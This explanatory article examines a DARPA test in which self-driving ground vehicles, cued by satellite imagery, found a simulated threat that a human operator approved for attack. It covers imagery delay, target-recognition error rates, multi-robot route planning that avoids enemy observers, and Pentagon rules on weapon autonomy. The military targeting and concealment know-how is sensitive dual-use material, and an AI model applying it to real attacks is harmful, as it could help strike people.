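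It is a reasonable guess that the image was commercial. According to GAO's *National Security Space* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the National Reconnaissance Office buys commercial images for the Defense Department, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency stores them and gives military commands access. These images are unclassified, so the United States can share them with allies more easily than images from its own spy satellites. That would suit European Command, which works with allied armies every day. But the reporting doesn't rule out a government satellite.

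The team may also have prepared the image in advance. Because the threat was simulated, it could have parked a mock-up on the range days earlier for a satellite to photograph, or marked a spot on an old picture. The run would still test how a vehicle responds to a cue, but not how fast a satellite can supply one.

### Where the time goes

The satellite industry uses the term data latency for the time between taking an image and delivering it, as ISS Tracker's *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* explains. A soldier who wants to know what is behind a ridge waits longer than that, because the satellite first has to receive the request and reach the area.

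Waiting for a reply to a request for imagery can be the slowest part. An industry executive told Defense One (2024) that military analysts in a quiet part of the world could wait weeks. He had an interest in saying so, because companies like his were asking for more money for a rival service, which the Space Force runs to buy analysis from commercial companies. That service had started some jobs within 24 to 72 hours.

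A satellite has to pass over the right place, and one with an ordinary camera also needs daylight and a clear sky. Under the usual contract, according to The Journal of Space Commerce, the customer accepts a wait of hours, days or longer, depending on the number of satellites and the cloud cover. Vantor, an American company with 10 imaging satellites, says it can revisit the same location 15 times a day. If those passes were evenly spaced, they would come 96 minutes apart, and the average wait for the next one would be 48 minutes. Vantor plans another fleet that could return every 15 minutes, with the first satellites due in 2027, according to Via Satellite's *Vantor Introduces New Satellite Classes for High Resolution Imaging, Frequent Revisits* (2026). Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but their images look so unlike photographs that analysts and software both need separate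 training to read them.

Satellite images now arrive much faster. In early tests of a new service still under development, Vantor (2026) delivered images in 15 minutes or less, and in 11 minutes at best. The company credits this to changes on the ground rather than in orbit. These are the seller's own figures, and they don't include the time needed to find a target in the image.

When American troops were leaving Niger in 2024, the Space Force bought commercial analysis of satellite data covering everything within 5 kilometres of their base. SpaceNews reports that the analysis reached security forces an average of about three and a half hours after the satellite collected the data, and that the team had cut this to an hour and a half by the end. That may be fast enough for guards watching for a gathering crowd or column of trucks, but it is slow for a scout vehicle looking for one tank.

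The Army is buying equipment to shorten this stage. TITAN is a mobile ground station that operates close to the units that need its data, which it receives from satellites and other sensors. The station in Washington state in 2020 was a stand-in for TITAN. *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that TITAN entered production in 2026 and that the Army expected eight within 18 months. There is no account of a TITAN station at Fort Knox.

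### Why a few minutes matter

Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle that can move at 10 km/h across country in any direction. By the time the image arrives, the vehicle may be anywhere in a circle whose area is

$$A=\pi(vt)^2$$

where $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the age of the image. After 30 minutes the circle has a radius of 5 kilometres and an area of about 79 square kilometres. After 5 minutes the area is only about 2 square kilometres. The delay is six times shorter and the area 36 times smaller, because the area grows with the square of the time.

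| Age of the image | Farthest the target could have gone | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8 km | 2 km² |
| 15 minutes (Vantor's early tests) | 2.5 km | 20 km² |
| 30 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² |
| 1.5 hours (best result in Niger) | 15 km | 707 km² |
| 3.5 hours (average in Niger) | 35 km | 3,848 km² |

A scout vehicle that drives at 10 km/h and can check the ground for 200 metres on each side covers 4 square kilometres an hour. It would need about half an hour to search the smallest circle and almost 20 hours to search the 30-minute circle, and the target would keep moving during the search.

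The circle is a worst case, because rivers, woods and steep slopes block much of it. After half an hour, a truck that keeps to a single road can only be somewhere on a 10-kilometre stretch. A dug-in gun does not move, so an image from the day before may still show where it is. The simulated threat at Fort Knox was probably of this kind, though the accounts do not record whether it moved.

The vehicle's journey adds to the delay. At 10 mph, the average for RACER's buggies in 2023, a scout needs 45 minutes to cover 12 kilometres. If it sets out with a 15-minute-old image, the target has had an hour to move by the time the scout arrives, and the circle covers 314 square kilometres. Even if the image were delivered instantly, the circle would cover 177 square kilometres. The distances at Fort Knox were short enough that this didn't matter much.

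The remedy is to keep updating the target's position while the vehicle travels. A separate DARPA programme, Oversight, aims to track up to 1,000 targets from space at once and know continuously where each one is, which the military calls "custody". People now direct each of the most capable satellites individually, which DARPA says adds delay and cannot scale to so many targets. Under Oversight, software would assign the satellites and a person would supervise. The first phase demonstrated tracking only in a computer simulation, according to UK Defence Journal's *BAE wins DARPA deal to advance autonomous space surveillance*. SatNews' *BAE Systems Secures $16 Million DARPA Contract to Advance Autonomous Space-Based Surveillance* (2025) reports that BAE Systems received $16 million in December 2025 to move the software onto satellites and ground stations. The accounts of Fort Knox do not mention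 Oversight.

### Detecting, classifying, locating and tracking

News reports use "finding a target" for several tasks that software can do well or badly independently of one another.

Detection means noticing that something of interest is in the picture, and classification means labeling it, for example as a "truck" or "tank". Even a correct label leaves out much that the operator has to judge before an attack, since both sides may drive the same model of tank and a truck may be full of refugees.

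How much the software can tell about an object depends partly on how much of the picture the object fills. Each pixel in Vantor's sharpest satellite images covers a square of ground about 30 centimetres wide. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide takes up roughly 23 by 12 pixels, enough to recognise a large vehicle and perhaps its general type. A standing soldier takes up only one or two pixels and could be mistaken for a fence post. A wide-angle camera on a ground vehicle does not show much more detail at 275 metres, the range of the simulated strike. If it has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 15 centimetres at that distance. A zoom lens with a tenth of that view gives ten times the detail but covers only a narrow slice of the hillside, so it is more useful when the target's approximate position is already known.

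To place an object on a map, the system needs the object's direction, which a camera provides, its distance, and the vehicle's own position and heading. An error of 1 degree in the heading shifts the result by about 5 metres at 275 metres and by 35 metres at 2 kilometres. Any error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position adds to this, and that error grows as the vehicle drives without GPS. Satellite images can be more accurate. Vantor states that the position of a pixel is right to within 5 metres, a standard that 90 per cent of points should meet. That is accurate enough for sending a scout to look, and a target moving at 10 km/h covers 5 metres in under two seconds. An industry source told Defense One (2026) that guiding a weapon from an image takes accuracy "within a couple meters".

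Tracking means following the same object from one picture to the next. The software predicts where each object should be in the next picture and matches new detections to those predictions. It can lose a truck that drives behind a barn. It can also confuse two trucks that cross paths and assign one truck's label and history to the other.

According to a Tom's Hardware headline, the Fort Knox vehicles "detected, tracked, and engaged" threats. Accounts of the run support "detected", but they do not describe a moving target to track. They also do not identify the sensor or say what label, if any, the software gave the object. RACER's driving software classifies its surroundings as grass, rock and trail. Finding a tank requires a model trained on tanks, and that model may have used separate cameras in the payload.

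### How software learns to recognise a target

Aided target recognition is software that marks possible targets in sensor data for a person to judge. Nearly all current versions use neural networks. To train one, people draw boxes around the objects in many thousands of pictures and label each box. A program then adjusts the network's internal numbers until the boxes and labels the network produces mostly match the human ones. On a new picture, the network proposes boxes and gives each a score for every label. It reports the boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but also raises more false alarms.

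The network identifies tanks by whatever features distinguished them from everything else in its training pictures. These may be the outline and gun barrel, or they may be churned mud and a desert background. The network works well on new pictures that resemble the training pictures and makes most of its mistakes on those that don't.

Camouflage weakens the features that the network relies on by breaking up an object's outline or blending it into the background. Decoys present the right features on the wrong object, and armies have used inflatable and wooden tanks since the Second World War. Fog, rain and dust blur the picture, and snow changes how everything looks. If the farm machinery of one country resembles the military vehicles of another, the network can make errors even on a clear day. People make these mistakes too, but they often notice when something is strange, while a network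 may give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training.

Prometheus was meant to take over work that large teams of analysts do at U.S. bases. An official on the project told Breaking Defense that the military trains such analysts "for years". C4ISRNET reported in 2020 that the program's accuracy was still improving. In some engagements that year, operators could send a drone to confirm a target before anyone fired.

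### What field tests have measured

The Army has demonstrated recognition software many times but has published few numbers about it. At Project Convergence Capstone 5 in 2025, soldiers tried it on small drones at Fort Irwin. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) reports that a drone took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back the targets it had detected, all without further human input. The results appeared on the map application that soldiers already carry. A squad leader called the system "a game changer". The article does not give the number of targets in the area, the share that the drones found or the number of false alarms. When it was published, the Army had not yet issued the software to units.

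A project for ground vehicles was at an earlier stage in 2026. Army researchers mounted sensors and a recognition model on a military vehicle, a robot dog and an eight-wheeled robot to look for mines and other explosives. Spotting mines is a different task from spotting tanks, but the vehicles face similar weather and vegetation. In *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection*, Lafontaine (2026) writes that the team still had to test the prototype in more climates, and lists sand, dust, foliage, snow and ice among the conditions it must handle. This article gives no accuracy figures either.

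Two older disclosures include numbers. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that had been trained to find a single missile in images taken at a slant. The Air Force then gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was correct about 25 per cent of the time, though its own confidence scores implied 90 per cent. The change of viewpoint had made both its answers and its confidence scores unreliable. Satellites and ground robots also see vehicles from different angles, so a model trained for one is of little use for the other.

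Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a 2024 Bloomberg article, compared soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps with Maven's software. The soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, and the Fort Knox vehicles presumably used something newer. The drop in snow is more likely to have persisted than the exact percentages, since the 2026 mine-detection team still had snow on its list. Snow is an obvious condition to test for a capability that European Command requested, but a mid-October test in Kentucky could not have covered it.

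### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects in a stretch of countryside, including cars, sheds, tractors and boulders, and 10 of them are targets. If it detects 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else, it would report 9 of the 10 targets and about 50 of the 990 other objects. About 15 per cent of its reports would be correct.

This surprises most people who meet it for the first time, because software that is right about 90 per cent of targets and 95 per cent of other objects sounds reliable. The trouble is that the other objects outnumber the targets by 99 to 1. In general, the share of reports that are right is

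$$P=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of objects that are targets, $d$ is the share of targets that the software catches, and $f$ is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. Catching every target would raise $P$ only from 15 to 17 per cent. Cutting the false flags from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent. A claim that software "detects 90 per cent of targets" therefore leaves out the number that matters more to an operator with 59 alarms to check.

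A good cue improves the odds by raising $p$, without any change to the software. If the 79 square kilometres where a target might be after half an hour contained 1,000 objects, only one of them the target, fewer than 2 per cent of the reports would be right at the same error rates. If the image were 5 minutes old, the circle would contain about 28 objects, and about 40 per cent of the reports would be right. Delay therefore lengthens the search and also makes each report less likely to be right, because the area grows to include more sheds and tractors.

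A test range can make the software look better than it is for the same reason. St. Vith Range presumably had few tractors on it that day. If almost every object that looks like a target is one, software with a high false-alarm rate will still seem to perform well. The same software might overwhelm its operator with false alarms on a Polish farm.

### What a second look can and cannot fix

Another way to remove false alarms is to check each report with a second sensor. If one machine reports an enemy tank, another looks at the same spot to confirm it. The Army tried this at Project Convergence in 2021, when four small quadcopters and four robotic combat vehicles searched the same ground and exchanged their findings. Colonel Andre' Abadie, who helped plan the event, called it "collaborative sensing" in an interview with Breaking Defense (2021).

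In the example with 1,000 objects, suppose a second sensor checks all 59 reports, with the same error rates as the first but independent errors. It confirms about 8 of the 9 real targets and only 2 or 3 of the 50 false ones. About 77 per cent of the confirmed reports are then right, up from 15 per cent. But because a target now has to pass both checks, about 2 in 10 are missed instead of 1.

The gain depends heavily on the two sensors making their mistakes independently. Suppose half of the 50 false reports come from decoys or odd-looking farm machines that fool both sensors every time. The second check then removes nearly all the other false reports but leaves those 25, and only about 24 per cent of the confirmed reports are right. If the two sensors made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 15 per cent, and the operator would have more confidence in the reports without good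 reason.

Two cameras side by side that run the same model tend to make the same errors. The errors overlap less if the sensors are of different types, view the target from different angles and use software trained on different data. An infrared camera detects heat, so a wooden tank that looks right in a photograph may look wrong in an infrared image. A satellite captures the top of a target and a ground vehicle captures its side, though a decoy good enough to pass as real in one view may well pass in the other. Using one family of recognition software for both views restores some of the overlap, since both could inherit the same gaps in training data. The Army's satellite and drone demonstration may have done this with the programs from Maven.

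At Fort Knox, the lead vehicle gave the operator a second look at whatever the satellite image had shown, and its small drone could have given a third from close overhead. The accounts do not mention whether anyone launched the drone to check the possible target, or whether the range held decoys or civilian vehicles that a second look could have ruled out.

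## How several robots divide the work

Even when vehicles can drive themselves and detect possible targets, a person or program still has to decide where each one goes and which ones stay back to watch. The vehicles also have to share what they find, and the plan has to keep working if one breaks down or loses radio contact.

### Who goes where

Suppose vehicles A and B have to inspect two points, one each, with these driving times:

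| | Point 1 | Point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Vehicle B | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |

Sending A to point 2 and B to point 1 takes a total of 10 vehicle-minutes, and both vehicles arrive after 5 minutes. A simple rule that sent A to its nearest point, point 1, would leave B with the 12-minute drive to point 2, for a total of 16 vehicle-minutes. Compared with that rule, the first assignment lengthens A's drive by 1 minute and shortens B's by 7.

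A plan that takes more total time is sometimes the better choice. For example, the 16-minute plan gets a camera to point 1 a minute sooner, which helps if point 1 is urgent and point 2 can wait.

Four vehicles can be paired with four points in 24 ways, and ten vehicles with ten points in over 3.6 million. In 1955 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published an efficient way to find the best assignment without trying them all. Military tasks are harder to assign, mainly because the value of one vehicle's task depends on what the others are doing. Watching over a meadow, for example, is useful only while another vehicle is crossing it.

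### Who makes the plan

A central planner is a single program that collects every vehicle's position and works out a plan for the whole team. It would find the 10-minute plan easily. But it needs a radio link to each vehicle, and if the enemy destroys or jams the computer it runs on, the team gets no new plans.

A team can also have one lead vehicle, with the others following at a set distance. Each follower needs little more than the position of the vehicle ahead, so a weak short-range radio may be enough. This works well for a convoy, but the team can't inspect two points at once because all the vehicles go to the same place. The team also needs a rule for which vehicle takes over if the leader breaks down.

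Vehicles can instead settle the plan by exchanging bids, as in an auction. The result depends on what they bid. If A and B bid their driving times to point 1, A wins with 4 minutes against B's 5, and the team gets the 16-minute plan. If each bids the extra time it would take to drive to the other point, B wins point 1 with 7 minutes against A's 1, and the team gets the 10-minute plan. The vehicles don't need a central computer, but lost messages can spoil the result. If A never receives B's bid, both vehicles may drive to point 1.

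Auctions also have trouble with jobs such as watching over a meadow. Dimmig, Wolfe and Moore (2023) note in *Multi-Robot Planning on Dynamic Topological Graphs using Mixed-Integer Programming* that such methods often treat robots as working independently towards a shared goal. The three researchers wanted robots to actively protect one another, so they chose a central planner.

Many working systems mix these arrangements. A central program may choose the destinations while each vehicle finds its own path, so that a vehicle can still get around obstacles such as trees when the radio link drops briefly.

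### What the vehicles tell one another

A message with a vehicle's position, condition and latest finding might take 100 bytes. Four vehicles sending one every second would need about 3 kilobits per second, while four video streams of 2 megabits per second each would need 2,500 times as much. Vehicles can therefore save bandwidth by exchanging short reports and sending pictures only when a person needs to see them. Short transmissions are also harder for an enemy to detect.

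The reports are useful only if the vehicles agree on where things are. If two vehicles' position estimates have drifted 20 metres in opposite directions, they may report one tank as two tanks 40 metres apart, or one may send the other to look at an empty patch of hillside.

When a vehicle stops sending messages, it is hard to tell whether it is lost or only out of radio contact. A program could treat a vehicle as lost after 10 seconds without a message, but one driving at 10 mph through a 100-metre dip would be out of contact for about 22 seconds. If the planner sends a replacement too early, two vehicles do the same job, but if it waits too long, no vehicle is watching. The usual solution is to give each vehicle instructions in advance for losing contact, such as to finish its current task, return to where it last had contact, or stop. Stopping is the safest choice on a test range, but it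 may leave a vehicle exposed to enemy fire in combat.

The Army has worked on robot teams for some time. In the U.S. Army's *Army demos advancements in robotics operations in subterranean environments*, an official says the "end goal" is a team that can complete a mission with very poor communications and little supervision. In October 2026, the month of the Fort Knox run, the Army tested prototypes in Morocco to see whether they could operate independently on rough ground under electronic attack (Trevithick, 2026, *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors*).

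### STALC, a planner for robot scouts

The best documented planner for a task like the one at Fort Knox comes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the Army Research Laboratory. *Stratified Topological Autonomy for Long-Range Coordination (STALC)* (Duggan, Goertz et al., 2025) describes how it moves a team of ground robots towards a goal while keeping them out of an enemy observer's sight as much as possible.

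The planner starts with a height map of the terrain and an estimate of where observers may be. A satellite image of a threat, like the one at Fort Knox, could supply such an estimate. Because the estimate is uncertain, the software draws many possible observer positions from it and calculates what ground would be visible from each. It then scores every small square of the map:

$$P=V\cdot\max\left(1-\frac{d}{d_{\max}},\,0\right)$$

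Here $V$ is the share of the sampled positions from which the square is visible, $d$ is the distance to the nearest likely observer, and $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance at which an observer could make out a robot. If a square is visible from 60 per cent of the positions, the nearest likely observer is 400 metres away, and $d_{\max}$ is 1,000 metres, the square's score is 0.36.

Connected areas with low scores, such as woods and the far sides of hills, become places on a graph, a network of places joined by routes. For each route, the software looks for a path that is both short and hidden. It treats the score of each square as the chance of detection there, and adds up the risk along the path:

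$$W=\sum_i -\ln(1-P_i)$$

The logarithm lets the software add the risks of separate squares instead of multiplying probabilities. A path through ten squares with a 5 per cent risk each scores 0.51, which gives the robot a 60 per cent chance of crossing unseen. A path through two squares with a 20 per cent risk each is slightly better, scoring 0.45 for a 64 per cent chance. This assumes that detection in one square is independent of detection in the next, which is only roughly true, since an observer looking the right way will probably see a robot in both. The formula also does not account for how long the robot spends in each square.

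The software next works out which routes a robot could watch from each place. Soldiers call this overwatch. One group stays where it can see the ground another group is crossing, and in bounding overwatch the groups take turns moving and watching. STALC lowers the penalty for a route when another robot is watching it. It can also lower the penalty when several robots cross together, and raise it when too few cross a dangerous stretch.

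A program called an optimiser then searches for the plan with the lowest total score for these risks and time. Suppose two robots have to cross an open stretch with a risk score of 10, or 2.5 if another robot is watching. Crossing together takes one step and scores 10 for risk. Taking turns takes two steps and scores 5. STALC adds 1 for movement in the first step and 2 for movement in the second, so the totals are 11 and 8, and the robots take turns. If the people in charge triple the weight given to time, the totals become 13 and 14, and the robots cross together.

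The planner calculates the tactics, but people set the weight given to each kind of protection, and these weights can change the whole plan. In a forest test, Duggan and colleagues first let the planner count overwatch only where it cut a route's penalty by at least half, and the two robots crossed one stretch in formation. When they lowered that threshold to 10 per cent, the robots took turns moving and keeping watch instead.

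### Planning fast enough to change the plan

The number of arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the team. Ten robots spread over 51 places and routes can be arranged in about 120 quadrillion ways at any one moment. STALC avoids this by counting the robots at each place without tracking which ones they are. A separate step then assigns individual robots to routes. On a simulated meadow of that size, with ten robots and 12 time steps, the optimiser took 3.7 seconds on average.

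In a broader comparison by Duggan and colleagues, a simplified version of STALC found the best plan in under 5 seconds on every graph, with up to 50 places and 200 robots. The other methods became impractical as teams and graphs grew. A robot driving at 10 mph needs almost a minute to cover 250 metres, so a planner this fast could revise the plan before the robot reaches its next piece of cover.

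Duggan and colleagues also tested the system on real wheeled robots, two in a forest and three in an urban area. A camera at the observer's position recorded when the robots were visible. To score the forest runs, the researchers added together the share of the distance that the robots covered out of sight, the share in formation and the share under overwatch, for a maximum of 3. Two robots in formation scored 1.78, two taking turns scored 1.65, and a robot on its own scored 0.85.

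The single robot's score is useful because it means that the robot was out of the observer's sight for 85 per cent of its route. Comparing it with the pairs' scores is less useful, because a robot on its own cannot score for formation or overwatch and so can never get more than 1. The score also does not measure whether a pair is harder to detect than a single robot, and two robots close together may well be easier to spot.

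The planner in these tests used information the researchers had supplied beforehand, and they listed updating the visibility map during a mission as future work. Johns Hopkins APL's *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors* describes a live demonstration with the Army Research Laboratory that seems to have gone further. The robots began with limited knowledge of the terrain and possible threats, revised their plans as information came in, and reached their target undetected. APL does not give the number of attempts or explain how hard the opposing side was looking, so the demonstration shows that replanning can work but not how often it does.

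No source links STALC to the Fort Knox run, but for local driving, STALC's robots used the Washington team's TerrainNet and the same kind of path planner as the RACER buggies. Fitting STALC to RACER vehicles should therefore be possible. But STALC treats all robots as identical, and the Fort Knox vehicles carried different payloads, so it would have to count each type of vehicle separately.

### OFFSET and its final experiment

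DARPA had fielded much larger robot teams five years before the Fort Knox test. Its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) began in 2017 and aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. Steinquest (2021), in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, reports that teams deployed over 100 robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell on 16 November 2021. The robots mapped the area and looked for a high-value target while avoiding simulated enemies.

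One team, CCAST, had hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles but ended up with 183 (44 ground robots and 139 drones). *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how CCAST divided the work among them. A human swarm commander loaded a mission plan and could add tasks. A central program called the dispatcher gave each task to the nearest free vehicle with the right equipment, unless the commander had picked a vehicle. Each vehicle then planned its own path. To inspect a building, the dispatcher sent five drones, one for each side and one for the roof.

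Choosing the nearest free vehicle is quick, but the result can depend on the order of the tasks. In the example with A and B, if point 1 comes up first, A takes it and the team gets the 16-minute plan. If point 2 comes up first, A is again nearest and takes it, B takes point 1, and the total is 10 minutes. The dispatcher may still have been a sensible choice for a swarm of that size, where another free vehicle is often close by.

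The vehicles communicated through a base station like those used for mobile phones, and a building or a clump of trees could cut a vehicle off. They planned their own paths, so they did not need the dispatcher for every turn. When a battery ran low, another vehicle could take over the task. This happened often with the drones, which could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, while the ground robots' batteries lasted through shifts of up to three and a half hours.

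Using so many vehicles also caused problems. Their GPS positions could be off by as much as 5 metres, so the team kept them 5 metres apart in a launch area that DARPA had deliberately made small. Vehicles blocked one another's paths, and a blocked drone used up its battery hovering while it looked for another route. Four ground vehicles have far less of this trouble, although one that broke down on a forest track could block the other three.

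A second team asked whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). OFFSET thus showed that software could assign work to far more than four robots. It was a weaker test of whether robots could find an enemy, because DARPA had marked the bombs, doorways and enemy fighters with AprilTags, printed patterns that a camera can read easily. Engineers rather than soldiers ran the swarm, and a DARPA contractor told Steinquest that the next step would be to train a soldier to do it.

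### What newer trials have added

More recent trials have used heavier vehicles and put soldiers in charge. In one, soldiers from four brigades used two of Overland AI's self-driving ULTRA vehicles on 15 missions, according to Defense and Munitions. Byron Boots, the leader of Washington's RACER team, co-founded Overland AI. Some soldiers took less than three minutes to plan two simultaneous missions, with more than 20 checkpoints in all and five tasks for each vehicle. Others gave vehicles new tasks partway through a mission when the enemy did something unexpected. In the article's account, which quotes only company staff, the soldiers divided the work between the vehicles.

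Larger exercises in 2026 combined more kinds of equipment. *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports on a group of UGVs at Project Convergence-Capstone 6, the largest experiment so far in the Army's modernisation campaign. In November, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) described a live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes, UGVs and existing missile systems. Words such as "fleet" and "coordinated" leave unclear whether people or machines did the coordinating.

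### Whether the Fort Knox vehicles were a pack

Tom's Hardware quotes a DARPA blog post that describes the four vehicles as "negotiating and surveilling the rolling landscape". "Negotiating" here means driving across the ground, and is not evidence that the vehicles bargained over tasks.

In the run, one vehicle went ahead and two moved up later. This looks like the start of bounding overwatch, and a planner such as STALC could produce the same pattern. In real overwatch, the waiting vehicles must be able to see the ground the scout is crossing. Campbell and Slayton report that the waiting vehicles were behind the scout, but not what those vehicles could see.

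At least two other methods could have produced the same movements. Engineers could have written a script that sent two particular vehicles to fixed positions as soon as the scout reported a target. Or the operator could have picked two vehicles on a screen and given each a destination.

The operator most likely gave the robots their orders, perhaps using positions that the engineers had chosen in advance. This is an inference from little evidence. The scout waited for instructions after it stopped, according to 商傳媒, and RACER's published papers on terrain mapping and path planning deal with one vehicle at a time, so they give no reason to assume that the programme's software also divided up tasks. However, DARPA knew from OFFSET how to let software assign tasks.

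The vehicles had different jobs in a common task, so "team" is a fair description. The evidence so far does not justify "pack", which implies that the vehicles divided the work among themselves, as wolves do.

A few changes to the test would separate the three explanations:

| Change to the test | Vehicles coordinate themselves | Fixed script | Operator's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the target to the other side of the hill without telling the operator | Support vehicles choose new positions | Support vehicles go to the old positions | Positions change only if the operator changes them |
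| Cut the operator's radio link when the scout stops | Support vehicles still move up | Support vehicles still move up | Support vehicles stay where they are |
| Disable the scout halfway | Another vehicle takes over | No vehicle takes over, unless the script covers this case | Another vehicle takes over only on an order |

The operator's link should be cut only in a run without live weapons. For the October run, a time-stamped record of every command and message would show whether the operator had sent the two vehicles forward. It might not distinguish a script from a planner, since both can send orders automatically. Telling them apart would require either examining the software or doing several runs with the target in different places.

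## What the human operator decides and what the rules require

The published accounts agree that a person controlled the attack, regardless of what moved the two supporting vehicles up the hill. The subheading of the Tom's Hardware article quotes the rule that a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement". The rule describes how DARPA set up the system. How much protection it gives depends on what the operator can see, how long they have to decide, and whether they ever refuse.

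### The decision on the range

The lead vehicle stopped halfway up the hill after finding a possible target. According to 商傳媒, everything the vehicles detected went to the operator, who decided how to respond and whether to attack. The operator could presumably also have asked for a view from another angle or left the object alone. Campbell and Slayton write that the operator could review the vehicles' findings before deciding whether to launch an explosive drone.

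The operator therefore decided to send the team, to accept that the object was an enemy, and to use a weapon on it. In war, the second decision is usually the hardest. At Fort Knox it was probably easy, because the satellite image had already shown the operator a simulated threat and there were unlikely to be civilians, such as refugees or farm workers, on the range.

The accounts do not describe the operator's screen. Live video might show a crew climbing out with their hands up, which a still picture with a box drawn around the vehicle would not. A map symbol labelled "tank" would give the operator nothing to check. It is also unknown how long the decision took, whether the operator refused any targets that day, and whether a commander had to agree.

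It is also unclear what would have stopped the weapon from firing without approval. Gregory said the robots do not fire until a person gives the order, which could refer to a switch that physically breaks the firing circuit, a program that waits for a message, or an instruction to the staff. The switch would still prevent firing if the software failed, but the program might not.

### How Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons

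The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

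Under the definition of semi-autonomous, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The Fort Knox system, as described, fits this definition.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | No attack |
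| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Software, though the operator can step in | The attack goes ahead |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Software | The attack goes ahead |

An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon attack its members. An operator who approved "the three vehicles beside that barn" would therefore be using a semi-autonomous weapon. A type of tank does not count as a group, so an operator who told the robots to attack any tank of a certain model would be using an autonomous weapon.

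The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it does not apply to a RACER buggy that carries only a camera, even if the buggy drives and searches by itself. It would apply if the buggy carried a rocket launcher.

These categories depend on how the designers intend the weapon to work, and they set no minimum for how carefully an operator must check each alarm. Someone who approves every alarm within a second without checking it is still operating a semi-autonomous weapon.

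### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central rule is that designers must let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". This rule is looser than a requirement for human oversight of lethal decisions, which is how people often summarise the directive.

The rule does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, then switching on a weapon that picks its own targets within those limits. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 text, Michael Horowitz, who headed the policy office behind it, told reporters that the rule "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

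The summary is therefore right that people must remain responsible, but it is wrong if it means that a person must decide on every death. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with care and within the law of war. Designers must give operators clear feedback and ways to switch functions on and off. The weapon must also work as expected in realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat it. An autonomous weapon could in principle be designed and used in a way that meets all of these requirements.

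Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the department for keeping the phrase without making it clearer. The vagueness has a purpose, since a missile battery defending a ship and a robot searching a village call for different amounts of human attention, but it also makes the rule hard to break. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the wording did not change in 2023 and has been central to the American position in UN talks.

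The directive also binds only the Defense Department. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces, according to *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two Pentagon under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development starts, and again before fielding. Each time, they check things such as the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a legal review. The weapon needs a new review if its software, kind of target or place of use later changes so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

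Four kinds of weapon skip this review, though the ordinary rules for buying and testing weapons still apply:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels from objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

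The Fort Knox system would fall into the first group if it had no setting that let it attack without approval. If it had such a setting, it would need the review even if soldiers planned to use the setting only rarely. The last group might include a jammer that switches itself on against enemy radios. DARPA's stated rule that a person approves "any type of engagement" would forbid the jammer from doing this, so the rule is stricter than the directive on this point.

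The experiment probably needed no senior approval in any case. The directive defines fielding as operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", and formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and reviewed a preliminary design. DARPA kept a person in charge of the weapon, but the review process did not require this. At that early stage, DARPA could have tried a fully autonomous attack on a dummy target without a senior review, although the general rule on human judgment would still have applied.

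In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, but the rule on human judgment still applies. Outsiders have little way to judge how strict the process is. In the first year after the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not discuss how it was carrying out the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

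### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

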